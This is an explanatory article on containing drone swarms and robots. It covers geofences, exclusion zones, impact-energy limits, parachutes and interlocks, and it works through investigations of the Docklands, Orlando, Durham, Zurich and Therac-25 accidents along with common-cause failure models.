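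The wind that brought down most of the swarm reached more than twice the drones' limit, so the crew had about half the space the investigators considered necessary. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, but the Bureau couldn't establish whether any left the exclusion zone. It concluded that the lack of space had not contributed to the accident but had increased the risk to bystanders.

An exclusion zone, like a fence, has a design limit. It is sized to contain drones that fail within an assumed range of height, speed and wind, but the weather that makes drones fail can also carry them out of the zone.

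### Why a geofence is not a barrier

The Docklands drones compared their measured positions with the stored boundary. A drone that crossed it would try to fly back. If it stayed outside, its software would shut down the motors and it would fall. A drone can detect the crossing only if its position measurement is right, and it can return only if its motors can overcome the wind. Even if the motor cut-off works, the drone falls outside the boundary, so a geofence needs an exclusion zone beyond it.

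In an accident at Durham in northern England on 29 March 2025, a drone's position measurement failed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that 540 drones were flying in an area about 50 metres across, with an empty zone extending another 60 metres in every direction. The drone climbed to 196 metres, outside its geofence, where its motors cut out. It came down in a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the empty zone.

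The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had caused errors in the position and altitude estimates that the drone's geofence depended on. The geofence eventually stopped the flight, but by then the drone was too high for 60 metres of empty ground to be enough. For a fall from 196 metres in an 8 m/s wind, the drag calculation that fits the Docklands table gives a horizontal distance of about 107 metres. The drone at Durham was a different model, but it landed 110 metres from the edge of the flying area.

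### The Orlando accident

In Orlando, Florida, the crew put the show in the wrong place, and the geofence moved with it. The drones' position measurements were not the problem.

On the evening of 21 December 2024, the drone-show company Sky Elements launched 500 drones from a small peninsula in Lake Eola. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported a crowd of thousands. The drones were the same model as at Durham, each about 27 cm square and weighing 990 grams. The nearest weather station recorded a wind of only 6 knots, or 3 m/s.

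Shortly before the show, about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. The layers of drones rose unevenly at take-off, and drones collided as they moved into their first picture. Dozens came down. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

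The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* listed several mistakes. The crew had not sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. According to the drones' logs, the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees. The geofence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard of 1 metre.

The NTSB replaced these findings with a final report on 15 September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), investigators found that the show's centre, as entered in the software, was about 5 metres from the intended spot. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the actual launch site. Neither WDBO nor FOX 35's *Orlando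 drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) mentions the missing file when describing the final report, so the file's part in the collisions is unclear.

An error of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres, and points farther away move more. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

The outdated geofence setting took away much less space. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, which let a drone go 4 metres farther before the software reacted. The drone that hit the boy reached 66 mph (about 30 m/s), according to FOX 35, and at that speed it would cover 4 metres in about a seventh of a second. Correcting the buffer alone would probably have changed little. The larger failure was that the ground software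 positioned the geofence along with the show, so the same wrong heading moved both towards the audience, whereas a net along the shore would not have moved.

The flight data also suggest that a safety margin calculated only for falling drones may be too small. The drone climbed to 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly and then descended. Even without air resistance, a fall from that height would reach only about 64 mph. The drone exceeded that speed before it crossed the geofence, so its motors were probably still driving it. It was travelling at about 45 mph when it hit the boy. The Docklands table would require roughly 30 metres of empty space for a drone at this height, and a drone flying sideways at 66 mph would cross that distance in about a second.

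The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years. After losing control of 43 drones, he let the rest finish the show because he judged that pausing them in mid-air would be more dangerous. They landed without further trouble. He later told investigators that a delay of 5 to 10 minutes and another run through his checklist might have changed the outcome. The boy's mother sued the company and the city, and the parties have reached a confidential settlement that still needs a judge's approval.

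WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings before launch. The company accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, independent checks and locked flight settings, which all make a wrong setting less likely. It has also enlarged its safety zones, the only change that protects spectators if a wrong setting is missed.

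### Rules for containing drones and robots

Aviation regulators in many countries use or accept a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it and issued version 2.5 in 2024. It divides the space around a drone flight into layers:

- The flight geography contains the planned flight.
- The contingency volume surrounds it and gives the crew or the software room to bring a straying drone back.
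- The ground risk buffer is the strip of ground beyond, where a drone should come down if that fails.

As a starting point, the buffer should be at least as wide as the drone's maximum height, although operators may justify a narrower one for a drone with rotors by calculating how it would fall. For the show at Docklands, which reached 126 metres, this rule would give a buffer of 126 metres. That is wider than the operator's 70 metres and the simple estimate of 111 metres at twice the wind limit, but narrower than the 144 metres from the estimate that includes drag.

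SORA also requires stronger evidence of containment when many people are outside the buffer. For the stricter cases, European guidance for the previous version required that no single failure could take the drone beyond the buffer, and that the drone would leave its flight and contingency volumes less than once in 10,000 flight hours. A ten-minute show with 500 drones adds up to 83 flight hours, so if each drone only just met that limit, one would leave its volumes about once every 120 shows.

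The rules at Docklands depended more on the operator. Australia's regulator required the company to follow the distances set in its own manual, with a general minimum of 30 metres unless the regulator approved less. The manual's distances were reasonable for the wind limit, but no physical barrier stopped the crew from launching with less space.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. It requires designers to assess the hazards of a robot installation and reduce them with measures such as guards, interlocked gates and sensors that stop the robot. Related standards specify details such as how far a gate or light beam must be from the danger. ISO 10218 deals mainly with robot arms and the cells around them. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, fits a warehouse fleet more closely because the fleet's hazards move around the building.

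### Fire inside the fence

These distance rules mostly concern moving machines, but a battery can injure people even when the device stays still. Ocado, a British online grocer, runs robots on a grid above stacks of crates, and people normally stay off the grid. In February 2019 a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover. The company traced it to an electrical fault in a charging unit, which had set a robot's plastic lid alight. In July 2021 three robots collided on the grid at its warehouse in Erith, near London, and started another fire. Keeping people off the grid protected them from the collision, but it couldn't contain smoke or stop flames from spreading through the stored goods.

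Each Docklands drone carried a 42.56 watt-hour battery, which holds about 153,000 joules when full. That is roughly a thousand times the drone's kinetic energy at 20 m/s, which is about 145 joules. A fence or net that easily stops the drone may not contain a fire in its battery, and a warehouse packed with robots has many batteries close together. Containing a fire takes fire-resistant walls, sprinklers, gaps between charging stations and materials that don't burn easily. The fence must also have exits that people can open from inside, so that it doesn't trap them with the smoke.

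## Hardware limits built into each device

An exclusion zone doesn't protect people who enter it, or people outside it if a drone leaves the zone. If a drone hits someone, the severity of the injury depends on the drone's mass, speed and construction. Designers can keep a device's energy low, soften its contact with people, slow its fall, or stop its software from carrying out dangerous commands.

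| Limit | What triggers it | What it needs in order to work | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mass and speed | Nothing, because it always applies | A task that a light, slow device can do | Cuts, eye injuries, battery fires |
| Blade guard or breakable frame | Contact | Undamaged parts of the right strength | The impact of heavy parts such as the battery |
| Parachute | Sensors or a person | Enough height, power and an intact line | The landing impact, and drift in the wind |
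| Mechanical stop or interlock | A part's position, or an unmet condition | Sound parts that nobody has bypassed | Any dangerous action it still permits |
| Independent motor cut-off | A person or a separate monitor | Its own power, sensors and radio link | The fall |

### Mass, speed and battery

A moving device carries the energy

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. If one of the 725-gram Docklands drones fell from the top of its show at 126 metres without air resistance, it would hit the ground at about 50 m/s with about 900 joules. Air resistance keeps it far slower. At an assumed 17 m/s, close to the value that fits the operator's exclusion-zone table, it carries about 105 joules. At its reported weight and speed, the drone that hit the boy in Orlando carried about 200 joules.

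Reducing the mass helps twice, because a lighter drone of the same size also falls more slowly. Drag grows with the square of the speed and with the area A that faces the air, so once it equals the drone's weight, the energy is proportional to

m² / A

Halving the mass therefore cuts the energy to a quarter. A designer who kept the Docklands drone's size and shape would have to reduce its mass to about 270 grams to cut its energy from 105 joules to 15. That is less than the weight of its battery alone, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau gives as 300 grams.

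Flying lower helps much less. Without drag, the drone needs to fall only 2.1 metres to reach 15 joules.

The battery voltage and the motor windings limit how fast a drone can fly under power, whatever the software commands. But a drone needs spare thrust to hold its position in wind or to survive the loss of a motor, so designers can't reduce this limit very far. The battery's capacity limits how long a runaway drone can stay up, but this limit is also loose. The Docklands drones could hover for about 26 minutes, and a drone flying at 10 m/s covers almost 16 kilometres in that time.

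A warehouse robot can injure a person through the initial impact and by crushing them afterward. A loaded 600-kilogram robot moving at 1 m/s carries 300 joules, and if it pins someone against a wall, its motors keep pushing. A slipping clutch, which disconnects the motor above a set force, also limits the crushing.

### American limits for flight over people

eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), the online text of the US federal rules, divides small drones into four categories. These were the rules in force in June 2026:

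| Category | Requirement for the drone | Flight over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 g) with everything on board | Allowed, but sustained flight over open-air crowds requires remote identification |
| 2 | Injures less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | As for category 1 |
| 3 | Injures less severely than a rigid object that transfers 25 foot-pounds (34 J) | Not over open-air crowds; elsewhere only over closed sites where people have notice, or without lingering above bystanders in the open |
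| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | As the approved flight manual or the regulator allows, with remote identification over crowds |

Drones in the first three categories also cannot have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The FAA (2021) compared this ban with American car-safety rules on window glass, which account for facial cuts because even medically minor ones can disfigure people.

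The Docklands drone carries 15 joules at about 6.4 m/s and 34 joules at about 9.7 m/s. At 17 m/s it carries 105 joules, seven times the category 2 threshold. It could still pass the test, because the thresholds describe the injury from energy transferred to a person by a rigid object. A drone that bends, breaks or glances off keeps some of its energy or uses it up in its own frame. To qualify for category 2, a drone that hits at 105 joules would have to do less harm than a rigid object that transfers 15 joules.

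The standards organisation ASTM (2021) publishes a method for estimating the injury a drone could cause by hitting someone. Its four procedures range from a simple calculation to rigorous impact tests, and each includes a safety margin. The applicant must first establish the drone's terminal velocity and the most probable worst-case angle of impact. American rules accept "test, analysis, or inspection" as evidence, so a drone with a category 2 label may not have undergone an impact test.

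An older, widely used threshold for fatal injuries, 80 joules, is much more lenient. *Final Report No. 2390*, by Switzerland's transport accident investigators (STSB), traces it to military research from around the First World War. A single energy figure is a crude guide, because a blow from the corner of a battery does more damage than the same energy spread over a flat surface.

These limits apply to each drone separately. If 500 compliant drones fall into a crowd, they hit far more people than one would, but each impact stays within the limit. Because the limit holds even when every drone fails at once, it is a useful complement to redundancy.

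### Blade guards and breakable frames

A propeller can cause a serious cut even on a drone that is barely moving. The tips of a 15-centimetre propeller that turns 15,000 times a minute travel at nearly 120 m/s. A guard is a ring or cage between the blades and the skin. It has to be stiff enough not to bend into the propeller, with gaps too small for a finger. It does little to reduce the harm from the drone's weight in a collision, and it gives the wind more surface to push against.

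Soft or breakable parts reduce the force of an impact as a slack net does, by stopping the device over a longer distance. Absorbing 105 joules takes an average force of 10,500 newtons over 1 centimetre, but only 2,100 newtons over 5 centimetres. Compressible foam or folding arms can supply part of that distance, and a frame that snaps absorbs energy as it breaks.

The battery limits how much protection a breakable frame can provide. At 17 m/s, the 300-gram battery of a Docklands drone alone has about 43 joules of kinetic energy, more than the category 3 threshold. If the frame breaks away and the battery hits someone directly, the light parts around it make little difference. A breakable frame can also leave sharp fragments, and one that cracked in an earlier knock may break in flight.

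### What a parachute has to do

A parachute reduces the impact by increasing the area that faces the air. Slowing the Docklands drone from 17 m/s to 6.4 m/s requires about seven times the total drag area. With a typical drag coefficient of 0.8, a round parachute would have to be about 67 centimetres across. If the parachute and its release mechanism add 100 grams, the drone has to land at 6.0 m/s to stay within 15 joules, and the parachute has to be about 76 centimetres across.

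A parachute also needs time to open. If it takes 1.5 seconds after a failure to open fully, the drone falls up to 11 metres first. A fall of 2.1 metres gives the drone 15 joules of kinetic energy, so a parachute like this gives incomplete protection against failures between about 2 and 11 metres, heights that drones in every light show pass through after takeoff and before landing.

A parachute slows a drone's fall, which also gives the wind more time to carry the drone sideways. A drone descending from 126 metres at 6.4 m/s takes about 20 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind moves it 157 metres in that time. The operator's exclusion zone for that wind was 70 metres wide, so a parachute can soften the impact but move it outside the zone.

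### Two Swiss parachute landings

In 2019 Swiss Post was carrying laboratory samples with drones made and operated by the American company Matternet. The four-rotor drones weighed up to 13.2 kilograms. In an emergency, each drone melted a wire to release a spring-loaded parachute from its container, and then stopped its motors.

On 25 January one of these drones came down on Lake Zurich under its parachute, which worked as intended. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019) reported that a short circuit had very probably cut the power to the drone's satellite positioning.

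On 9 May another drone was returning empty to a Zurich hospital when it began to vibrate and pitch violently. It had three units for measuring acceleration and rotation, but its software could use only two of them. The STSB found that the two in use disagreed more and more, and the software couldn't determine which was right. After about 22 seconds the difference passed a limit and triggered the parachute. A sharp edge on the frame cut the parachute's line as the canopy opened. With its motors off, the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood, some 50 metres from a group of young children. Nobody was hurt, but neither the children nor their two teachers heard its warning siren.

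The investigators did not find the source of the vibration, though they considered a bird strike or a damaged propeller likely. They concluded that newer software, which could compare all three units and isolate the one that disagreed, would have given the supervisor more time to end the flight under control. In both incidents the emergency system acted before the supervisor could intervene, and the investigators recommended revising the conditions that trigger it.

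Swiss Post asked for parachute lines with metal braiding, two lines instead of one, and a louder whistle, according to GearBrain's *Drone delivery service grounded after crash close to playing children*. An international parachute standard published eight months before the crash had already addressed the sharp edge, requiring that edges not catch, damage or cut the lines.

The impact would have been dangerous even if the parachute line had stayed intact. The drone was supposed to descend under its parachute at 3 to 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, it has 165 joules of kinetic energy at full weight and, according to the STSB, about 118 joules when empty. To land with 15 joules at full weight, it would have to descend at 1.5 m/s, which requires about eleven times the drag area. A parachute of practical size can therefore reduce the chance that a heavy drone kills someone, but the landing would still not be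 harmless.

### Parachute tests, false alarms and weight

The current edition of the standard (ASTM, 2025) sets requirements for the design, manufacture and testing of drone parachutes. *sUAS Parachute Achieves Drone Safety Certification* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2024) describes how testers cut all power, stop individual motors, and deploy the parachute from the drone's maximum altitude to check that it survives the shock. A parachute for the Freefly Alta X, a large camera drone, received certification after 45 flight scenarios, according to *Archer First Response Systems, Drone Rescue Systems Complete Latest ASTM Standards* (McNabb, 2023).

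Forty-five trials can reveal a bad design, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the parachute opened properly every time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The tests also start with a sound parachute, so they don't show how well one would open after two years folded in a damp container.

An operator also needs to know how often the system activates by mistake. The maker of SafeAir, the parachute that Unmanned Systems Technology describes, claims the lowest false-positive rate, but an operator can't work out the rate from a ranking. Suppose a drone loses control on one flight in 10,000 and its parachute opens 95% of the time. Uncontrolled falls drop from 100 per million flights to 5. If the system also stops the motors by mistake on one flight in 10,000, and the parachute again fails 5% of the time, the figure rises to 10, still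 far below 100. The parachute would make uncontrolled falls more frequent only if false activations were more than 19 times as common as real emergencies. But at one false activation per 10,000 flights, an operator running 500-drone shows would have one about every 20 shows.

The added weight shortens flying time. For the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly as mass^1.5. An extra 100 grams would cut the Docklands drone's hovering time from 26 minutes to about 21, which is still enough for a ten-minute show. If the parachute failed to open, the heavier drone would hit the ground with about 136 joules instead of 105.

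### Stops, interlocks and motor cut-offs

Some hardware limits restrict what the software can make a device do. A mechanical stop is a solid block, such as a pin at the end of a robot's lifting mechanism, that keeps a part from moving too far. It needs no power or sensors and only has to be stronger than the motor. It does not prevent dangerous movements within the permitted range.

A drone can have interlocks too. For example, a designer could wire contact switches like those missing from Amazon's MK30 directly into the circuit that stops the motors, so that no software error could stop them in the air. The same wiring would block an emergency cut-off in flight. To allow one, the designer would have to add a separate bypass, which could fail.

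A motor cut-off is most useful if it works when the flight controller has failed, and this requires separate parts:

- **Power.** A short circuit in the main supply must not disable the cut-off or the parachute release that goes with it. Cutting all power does stop the motors, but it can also leave the parachute in its container.
- **Sensors.** A cut-off that acts on the flight controller's position estimate can't detect that the estimate is wrong. The Zurich drone's emergency system had a related weakness, since it depended on the same pair of sensors that the drone was using to fly.
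- **Radio link.** If the crew's normal link fails because of interference or a crashed laptop, they need another way to send the command, preferably on another frequency.

Suppose a drone flies out of control on one flight in 10,000 and its cut-off fails 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one flight in a million. If a tenth of the runaways have a cause that also disables the cut-off, both happen on about 11 flights in a million.

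The Docklands crew could stop a drone's motors at once with an emergency switch on a hand controller. The copilot used it on a drone that had flown away. The crew first had to link the controller to the drone through the laptop software, so the switch was not fully independent of the ground control station. Less than a minute after the pilot noticed the runaway, the station began to lose contact with almost 400 drones.

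It is hard to decide what a device should do when it loses its link. A warehouse robot can safely stop whenever its permission signal disappears, but if drones followed the same rule, radio interference could bring down a whole show. A drone can safely stop its motors only above empty ground or water. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that almost 90 drones fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour in May 2026, in a failure attributed to radio interference, and that nobody was injured. The same number falling on spectators could have killed people.

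The ground also has to be empty where the drone will land, not just directly below it. If a runaway drone moves towards a crowd at 10 m/s and the pilot takes two seconds to react, it covers 20 metres before its motors stop. From a height of 30 metres, an 8 m/s wind can then carry it about another 24 metres, so waiting until the drone is 40 metres from the crowd is probably too late.

### What the interlocks on the Therac-20 had hidden

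The best-documented case of software replacing interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength.

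An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that prevented this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software checks instead. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The correction exposed an error in the program:

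1. The software read "x" and chose the settings for the strong beam.
2. It began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. It checked for changes by the operator only while it was setting the first magnet, because it then cleared the flag that activated the check.
4. The operator changed the mode to electrons after that point but before the eight seconds were over.
5. A separate part of the program read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position, while the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays.

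The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (units of absorbed radiation) instead of the intended 180. He died five months after the overdose. The same thing happened to a second patient in Tyler in April, and he died three weeks later.

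The Therac-25 had an interlock that shut off the beam, but only after about 0.3 seconds, by which time the patient had received the overdose. An interlock on the turntable's position could have kept the beam from starting. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, a consultant recommended an independent device to check that position, but AECL had not installed one by the time of the Tyler accidents.

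The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Students at the University of Chicago trained on one, and whenever a new class started, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week. The problem then disappeared for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that students triggered the error by correcting their entries in unusual ways. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the staff had treated a potentially lethal fault as a nuisance.

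The interlocks protected patients, but they also made the software look safer than it was. AECL then reused parts of that software in a machine without the same protection. Before removing an interlock, an engineer should therefore find out how often it has been triggered and why. A clean accident record doesn't show this, because it reflects the software and the interlock together.

In *The Therac-25*, a review of the case three decades later, Leveson (2017) wrote that companies still often replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the backups that remain.

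## Causes that disable many devices at once

Low weight and propeller guards limit the injury a falling drone can cause, even when 500 others fall with it. Spare parts and spare drones are less dependable, because whatever disables the working units can disable the spares too. The nuclear industry has worked on estimating such common-cause failures since the 1970s, and its simplest model shows how quickly they reduce the benefit of redundancy.

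### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model dates from 1975 and is perhaps the most common approach across industries, according to lecture notes by Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It splits the failure rate λ of each unit into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only one unit. The second covers failures from a shared cause, which in this model disables every unit in the group. β is therefore the probability that when one unit fails, all the others fail with it.

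Suppose that two identical units back each other up and that each fails with probability p during a flight. Both fail with a probability of about

P = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p = 0.001 and no shared causes, this is one in a million. With β = 5%, the first term is 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005, so the two units fail together about 51 times as often. Adding more units of the same kind then achieves almost nothing:

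| Identical units, any one of which is enough | Chance that all fail, β = 0 | Chance that all fail, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |

Changing the voting rule doesn't help either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a pair that needs one working unit with a trio that needs two, and the term for shared failures is the same in both formulas. Reducing β from 5% to 1% makes the pair fail together about a fifth as often, a reduction that adding units can't achieve.

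The effect is far larger in a swarm with many spares. For the 1,000-drone show that needs 990 working drones, a β of 5% raises the chance of a spoiled picture from 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has a checklist of 37 questions about separation, diversity, training, the environment and similar topics. It gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and the parts that carry out the action. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, allows values from about 0.1% to 30% and gives more weight to operating procedures than to any other factor, including physical separation.

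Rausand and Lundteigen report that even designers find some questions on the IEC checklist ambiguous, that nobody has explained its scores, and that correcting one or two weaknesses may leave β unchanged. Software needs different questions. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the beta factor model to software by looking for features that could make redundant programs fail together.

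These ranges may not apply to a drone show. The drones are usually the same model, run the same software and fly in the same air at the same time, so β could be well above 10%. The β model also oversimplifies by assuming that a shared cause always disables the whole group. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, distinguishes complete failures from partial ones, in which several units fail but some survive. Even a partial failure can disable far more of a swarm's drones than its spares can replace.

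### Where shared causes come from

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. If a gust brings down a whole swarm, the root cause is wind too strong for the drones. The coupling factors are their shared wind limit and location. An operator can address the root cause by using stronger drones, or the coupling factors by sending up fewer at a time.

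Diversity weakens the coupling, but it works much better against some causes than others:

| Shared cause | What the devices have in common | Does diversity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wind, rain, dust or cold | Against rain or dust that confuses one kind of sensor, but not against wind too strong for every model |
| Positioning and radio signals | Satellites, a reference receiver, a radio band | Yes, if the backup uses a different signal or none, such as a camera |
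| Software update | The same new defect | Yes, if some devices run a different program without the defect |
| Loaded data | A show file, map or boundary | No, because different devices will follow the same wrong data |
| Battery batch | A manufacturing fault | Yes, it limits how many fail together |
| Ground control station | A laptop, a network | Yes, if a second control system has its own software, power and radio link |
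| Operator | A pilot, a procedure, a deadline | Only if a second person judges independently |

These causes don't have to disable every device at the same time. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room, where the humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between failures. Batteries from a weak batch could also fail at different times, and the first failures would then give the operator a chance to ground the other drones.

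If a battery batch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that cuts the power in flight, an operator who uses that batch for every drone in a show has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all. Dividing the drones equally between two such batches lowers the chance of losing them all to one in a million, but raises the chance of losing at least half to about 1 in 500. Using different batteries across a swarm makes it less likely that all the drones fall together, but the average number that fall stays the same. Using different sensors inside one drone, by contrast, can prevent that drone from falling.

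A software update can spread a fault through a fleet within minutes. In the MK30 crashes at Pendleton, one update made two drones cut their motors in flight. Operators can limit the damage by installing an update on a few devices first. This works well if an ordinary condition such as rain triggers the defect in every device, but it is likely to miss rare defects. If a defect appears once in 10,000 car-days, a trial with 50 cars for a week has only about a 3% chance of revealing it.

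A second drone model doesn't protect against wrong data, and it wouldn't have helped in Orlando, where the crew entered the wrong position for the centre of the show. Someone could catch such an error by measuring the launch site again and comparing the result with the file, as long as the second measurement doesn't start from the same wrong map.

### The Docklands accident

The Docklands accident resulted from a combination of strong wind, a software update that the crew didn't fully understand, and a pilot who had too much to do. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the accident largely from a recording of the ground control station's screen and microphone.

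On the evening before the show, the wind was well above the drones' limit of 8 m/s, so the crew reduced a planned test with ten drones to a brief hover at 10 metres. On the day of the show, 14 July 2023, they measured the wind only at ground level. Their readings between 17:50 and 18:17 were mostly between 5.5 and 7 m/s, with one gust of 15 m/s. The forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away was for about 9 m/s with gusts of 14 m/s.

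The pilot pointed out that nobody had checked the wind at the height of the show. The company's latest wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to check it, but neither checklist mentioned this option and the pilot didn't know about it. The Bureau thinks a test drone would very likely have encountered the same conditions as the swarm.

The pilot was also short of time. The pilot had to move the show to clear the boat's mast, and had never used the software function for doing so. A colleague who had agreed to help by telephone called back eight minutes late. The adjustment took 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch, although someone familiar with the software could have done it in about five. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot took over several of the copilot's tasks, including dealing with the client and the support crew. Nobody measured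 the wind after 18:17.

Several people wanted the show to go ahead. The client had asked for a decision by 18:15, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot and therefore senior to the pilot in charge, repeatedly said that conditions were good enough. The copilot was therefore less useful as an independent check. The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified".

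The pilot gave the launch command about a minute later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, and a ten-second countdown begins |
| About 18:30:40 | The station lists errors for 45 drones, indicating that they are out of position |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 drones are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts to move from the launch site to the show area |
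| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
| By 18:31:41 | More than half of the drones have errors |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position but hasn't selected any drones, so the command fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second command reaches all connected drones, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:15 | Ten drones have autopilot failures |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

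Seven of the drones still in contact were trying to continue the show, and the pilot ordered them back. The last working drone returned 9 minutes and 56 seconds after the launch command. By then, 427 of the 500 drones had ended up in the harbour, and divers later recovered 236 of them.

As the swarm moved towards the show area, the wind displayed on the screen rose from 8.3 m/s to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds. At a given speed over the ground, air resistance grows roughly with the square of the wind that a drone has to resist, so at 18.5 m/s a hovering drone needs about five times as much sideways force as at 8 m/s. A drone gets this force by leaning into the wind. The logs that the manufacturer analysed showed motors at full power and drones tilted by up to 53 degrees. At that angle, a drone needs total thrust of

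1 / cos 53° ≈ 1.66

times its weight just to stay at the same height. The manufacturer concluded that the motors couldn't provide enough lift and the drones slowly sank.

The Bureau also attributes losses to collisions and failsafe actions. However, most drones were still in hold mode when the station lost contact, which supports the manufacturer's explanation for those drones. Engineers would count the drones that the wind overpowered as common-cause failures. Drones that were flying properly until another fell on them would count as cascading failures, in which one failure causes the next.

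Interference with the satellite signals or a takeover by an outsider could also have put many drones out of position at once. The investigators ruled out false satellite signals because the positions on the screen matched the security camera footage. They found no unexplained commands, and drones that someone had sent to new positions would probably not have reported being out of position.

### A wind reading without an alarm

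A new version of the ground control software calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt, motor speeds and positions, and displayed it in the upper right corner of the pilot's screen throughout the flight. The displayed speed reached the 8 m/s limit ten seconds after the launch command and 9.9 m/s ten seconds after that. The pilot then had about half a minute before the swarm left the launch site.

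Neither pilot knew that the software displayed the wind speed. The company had relied on practice flights and occasional advice from the manufacturer to teach its pilots the new version, and it didn't check that they had all learned the same functions. The software didn't sound an alarm or flash when the wind exceeded the limit. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind speed.

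The Bureau concluded that the missing alarm increased the risk but did not class it as a cause of the accident, because nobody could establish whether an alarm would have made the pilots aware of both the display and the danger. This judgement is cautious, since the same software already showed pop-up messages when an upload or a command failed, which the crew had to acknowledge. A similar message about the wind would have been hard to miss.

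ATSB chief commissioner Angus Mitchell stressed in *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) that pilots should know all the functions of their software. An alarm can still help, because even a trained pilot can overlook a number while watching 500 drones, but it is useful only if the pilot knows what to do next.

### Why spare drones could not help

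About 15% of the Docklands drones stayed out of the water. At that rate, an operator would have had to launch about 3,400 drones to keep 500 working, and about 2,900 would have fallen. Launching the system's maximum of 1,024 would have left about 150 working and put about 875 in the harbour.

Spare drones on the ground would not have helped, because they would have faced the same wind. Another model from the same manufacturer would have had the same stated wind limit, since 8 m/s applied to all its drones. A stronger model might have coped, but if only half the swarm could withstand the wind, the weaker half could still have fallen onto the other drones or into the harbour.

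Launching fewer drones at a time would have reduced the loss. The swarm took off in ten layers of 50. If the crew had launched one layer and waited, they could have seen the position errors with at most 50 drones at risk. The batteries could power a show of 16 to 18 minutes, and this one was planned to last ten, so a short pause was possible. The operator has since added several points during the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

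### Two drones and one crane

A shared cause can also affect devices that fly separately. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, an independent website, reproduces the NTSB's factual records of the collisions in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

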